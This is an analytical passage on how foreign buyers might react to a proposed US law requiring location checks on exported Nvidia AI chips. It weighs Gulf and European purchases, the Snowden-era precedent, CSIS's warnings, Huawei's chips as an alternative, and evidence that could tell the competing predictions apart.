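Most of the published claims about foreign customers' views come from organisations that represent sellers. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee that ITI represents 80 companies. Its members include cloud providers, which buy chips and sell services, but it doesn't represent foreign customers such as a ministry in Riyadh or a bank in Mumbai. Flynn writes that allies and partners increasingly express concerns about American technology that he calls unfounded. His examples are unnamed countries that are replacing American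 software. A government can fairly easily replace an office program with an open-source one, but it has no free substitute for a GPU.

Purchases are more informative, and the clearest examples are in the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on the condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies went ahead. G42 had already faced a choice between suppliers. It began removing Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024, and its chief executive said publicly that G42 couldn't work with both sides.

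These buyers wanted the best chips in very large numbers, and their governments were seeking closer ties with Washington. A smaller company with less to gain might be less willing to accept such conditions. The conditions these buyers accepted also weren't identical to a signed ping and a government register, but they gave American officials more say over the buyers' operations than a report-only location check would.

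European governments talk much more about technological independence, yet their flagship projects still use American chips. In June 2025, the French AI company Mistral announced a computing service that it presented as a European alternative to the American clouds and planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Deutsche Telekom announced an industrial AI cloud in Germany with 10,000 Nvidia chips. These purchases show how much Europe depends on Nvidia, but neither tested whether buyers would accept monitoring such as a location check.

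India has taken a similar course. In January 2025 its government announced the first 18,693 processors for a subsidised national pool, and roughly three-quarters were Nvidia H100s and H200s. Ministers also want an Indian-designed GPU within a few years, and they wanted one before any American tracking law was close to passing. If India buys fewer American chips in 2030, the Chip Security Act will be only one of several possible reasons.

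The department would be most likely to demand pings in Southeast Asia, where governments have already done some monitoring of their own. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. Two months earlier, a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a plan to install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, and the trade ministry said the plan was not a government project. The episode shows some interest in Huawei, but also that Malaysia is careful about American objections.

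Nvidia's latest sales don't yet show how buyers reacted to the compulsory version of Fleet Intelligence, because the quarter ended five weeks before Nvidia announced the requirement. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives sales of $47.5 billion for the group that includes AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, up 195% in a year. By subtraction, sales to the largest cloud companies rose about 71%. The faster-growing group probably includes most of the foreign neoclouds, but it also includes American customers.

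Even a fall in foreign demand might be hard to see at first, because when a product is scarce, the seller can replace a departing customer with the next in the queue. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion during the quarter, so the company was counting on strong future demand months after the House committee had passed the bill unanimously. This suggests that any losses it expects are small compared with the growth.

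### The surveillance revelations of 2013

The closest precedent began in June 2013, when newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA. The documents showed that the agency was collecting data from major American internet companies. This gave foreign customers a strong reason to distrust American technology, and analysts tried to estimate how much business American companies would lose.

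The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, forecast in August 2013 that American cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, depending mainly on whether they lost about 10% or 20% of the foreign market. ITIF relied partly on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of non-American respondents said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. Forrester, a research company, then suggested that losses could reach $180 billion if customers also left other kinds of outsourced computing.

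That November, Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment, reported that its orders had fallen 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia from a year earlier. A senior executive said the revelations were making some customers pause and rethink. But orders also fell 18% in both India and Mexico, and emerging economies were having a poor year, so the revelations were probably not the only cause.

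Later sales were better than the gloomier forecasts. Amazon's cloud division, the largest in the world, took in $3.1 billion in 2013 and $12.2 billion in 2016. Cisco's annual revenue slipped from $48.6 billion to $47.1 billion, then recovered to $49.2 billion within two years of the Snowden revelations. ITIF nevertheless argued in 2015 that the total cost to American technology companies would probably far exceed $35 billion. ITIF could still be right, because a company can quadruple its sales and still miss orders it would otherwise have won, but nobody can observe how much Amazon would have sold without the revelations.

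The clearest losses came from governments. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with Verizon in 2014 and cited the surveillance. Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's in December 2013, and an official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined the American bid. In China, Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014.

Private customers mostly stayed, even when they had another choice. Microsoft set up a separate German cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data, so that American authorities could not simply demand it from Microsoft. The German cloud cost more than the ordinary service and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018, about two years after it opened. Many companies had said they wanted protection from American surveillance,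 but too few were willing to pay more and give up features for it.

The response to Snowden's disclosures suggests that opponents overstate the likely losses among private buyers. The NSA had secretly collected the contents of people's messages, and one of Snowden's documents showed its staff opening a box of Cisco equipment to plant a device in it. A location check would be public and would reveal only roughly where some machines were. If customers kept buying after learning what the NSA had done, a location check shouldn't drive many of them away.

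The Snowden precedent is less reassuring in other respects. A legal requirement would remind buyers of American control each time they ordered chips or filed a report, whereas memory of a scandal fades. Many European governments trust Washington less than they did in 2013 and now spend public money to reduce their dependence. The precedent is also little guide to how customers would react to an off-switch, because nothing that Snowden revealed would have let the NSA shut down a customer's business by refusing to renew a licence.

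### How strong CSIS's warning is

In an essay for CSIS, Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma are more cautious than the trade groups. They write that controls like the Chip Security Act risk eroding trust "if not carefully calibrated" and warn against introducing them too early. Responding to the original bill, they recommend a technical review and voluntary checks. The later bill still has a short timetable, but it allows audits in place of pings, which partly provides the calibration they wanted.

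The essay's main parallel is the F-35, an American fighter jet that depends on American software and support. It says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have walked back or reconsidered purchases, partly out of concern about American control. This is a good example of buyers treating dependence as a drawback, but the essay also cites rising prices and a wish for strategic autonomy. Other allies made the opposite choice. Denmark decided in October 2025 to buy 16 more F-35s, even though the US president was openly demanding Greenland, a Danish territory, that year. Countries that reject the F-35 can also buy a good European fighter, whereas no European chip yet matches Nvidia's for training large models.

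CSIS also says that the Clipper chip caused American companies commercial losses while European and Asian firms sold alternatives. It gives no figures, and the US restrictions on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s are a simpler explanation for much of the damage, because they let foreign companies sell products that American companies could not. As with the H20, the export restrictions and the loss of trust happened at the same time.

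The H20 affair, CSIS's third example, shows that Chinese officials can provoke a backlash against a chip even when nobody has found a tracker in it. A legal requirement would give them a stronger argument, and CSIS is probably right that Beijing would use even a limited one to promote its own chips. How many foreign buyers switched would depend on whether China had chips to sell them.

### What a departing customer could buy

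Huawei is the most serious alternative, but its supply is limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A single Nvidia order the following month was for more H20s than that. Huawei has since planned large increases, but Chinese makers still can't meet all of the demand in China, so any chip Huawei sells abroad is probably one that a Chinese company wanted.

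Huawei's 910C, its leading chip in 2025, had roughly a third of the raw speed of Nvidia's B200 in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times as much electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for each calculation. A Gulf buyer with cheap power might accept the extra electricity use, but a German operator would find it very expensive.

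Newer chips have probably widened the gap. Huawei's 2025 roadmap included a chip for 2026 that could do 2,000 trillion four-bit operations a second. Many AI systems can use this low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip at 35,000 to 50,000 trillion, and systems built around Rubin have now shipped. Customers notice a smaller difference than these ratings suggest, because memory and software also limit speed, but a gap this large is hard to close by adding chips.

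Running a finished model, called inference, is less demanding than training one. Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*, quote Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, as saying that many inference tasks don't need high-end chips, although training the largest models still does. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper that has reason to praise domestic chips, so Xiang's admission about training carries some weight. Tao and Chi also report that Huawei and China Mobile tested an inference system on a live telecoms network in June 2026. A foreign ministry that only wants to run a chatbot for its staff could therefore switch away from Nvidia more easily than a laboratory that trains models.

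Software keeps many customers with Nvidia. Developers have written for its CUDA platform for nearly two decades, and moving a large system to another chip can take months of engineering. Huawei moved its own platform, CANN, to open-source development in September 2026, which should make switching easier over time. Investors have been optimistic about Chinese chipmakers for a while. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, rose 15.7% in one day in August 2025, and that people increasingly viewed such companies as real competitors to Nvidia, "at least in China".

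Outside China, a buyer would also have to consider how Washington might respond. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei probably developed or made them with American technology. Europe and India also have doubts about Chinese equipment, and many of their governments have kept Huawei out of 5G networks. A customer who left Nvidia for Huawei to avoid American monitoring would have to worry about the Chinese government instead.

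The European and Israeli companies that CSIS has in mind avoid that problem but have less to offer. Europe's makers of AI chips mostly sell processors for inference or for small devices. Graphcore, the best-known British challenger to Nvidia, struggled commercially, and SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024. Intel has owned Habana Labs, an Israeli designer of training chips, since 2019. These countries have many skilled engineers, and guaranteed demand for neutral chips could help a new company grow, but that would take too long for a customer who needs 20,000 GPUs in 2027.

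### The six companies' prediction

In the June 2026 letter, the companies predicted the opposite. They wrote that better verification would give customers and manufacturers confidence that they were following the rules, leading to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They also expected access to new markets.

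All six companies, including GeoComply, specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology and would probably gain customers from the law. The title of OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, could mislead readers, because the backing came from these companies and not from the chipmakers. The six are better able to judge whether tracking works than whether a customer in Thailand will buy more GPUs.

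Like the bill's other supporters, they expect evidence about earlier shipments to persuade doubtful officials. That can happen only where licences limit sales. The Gulf approvals fit this pattern, since Washington allowed the sales once it had security conditions it could accept. High-level diplomacy also helped, and an ordinary company in Kuala Lumpur can't count on that.

A buyer that needs no licence has no approval to speed up, so the check brings only drawbacks. In November 2026 the United States added licensing rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The companies' prediction is now more plausible there, because officials might approve a sale with the check that they would refuse without it. Both forecasts could then be right if sales rose to cloud companies in Malaysia but fell to government ministries in France.

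### Observations that would tell the predictions apart

Nvidia's total revenue would be a poor test, because demand for AI chips could double again and hide a real loss of foreign customers. More specific evidence would help:

| What to watch | Would support the prediction of losses | Would support the prediction of gains | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders from foreign neoclouds | They grow more slowly than orders from similar buyers that need no check | They grow as fast or faster | New licensing rules in some countries |
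| Licence decisions | Applicants that use checks wait as long as before | They get faster approvals and larger shipments | Officials may favour companies they already trust |
| Government tenders | Buyers exclude chips that report to a foreign state | Buyers accept or ask for location checks | General policies to buy local products |
| Huawei's sales abroad | They rise when American checks begin | They stay small even when Huawei has chips to spare | Shortages, subsidies and US threats |
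| Resale prices | Honest buyers pay more for chips without a check | Chips with a good location record sell for more | Smugglers would also pay more for unmonitored chips |

Nvidia's new requirement applies only to foreign neoclouds, so its effect on orders can be tested. If their orders in 2027 fell behind those of both American neoclouds and foreign companies that buy GPUs for their own use, distrust of Fleet Intelligence would be a likely reason. The comparison would work best in countries such as Germany, India and Japan, because the November licensing rules could reduce orders in Malaysia or Singapore whatever buyers thought of the tool. Nvidia has the figures but doesn't publish them in this form, and Congress could ask for them.

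The Commerce Department could run a better test, since Huizenga's amendment lets it choose between audits and pings. It could assign the two methods at random among similar buyers in one country, then compare their later orders to see how much the pings themselves put customers off. It would also need to publish how long each group waited for licences, since the six companies' prediction depends on those waits.

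Any such test would need several years. Any gains would come early, because officials can approve a waiting application within weeks, but lost sales could take longer to appear. A customer who had lost trust would probably keep its existing GPUs until they needed replacing, perhaps four or five years later, and by then Huawei or a European company might have something better to sell.
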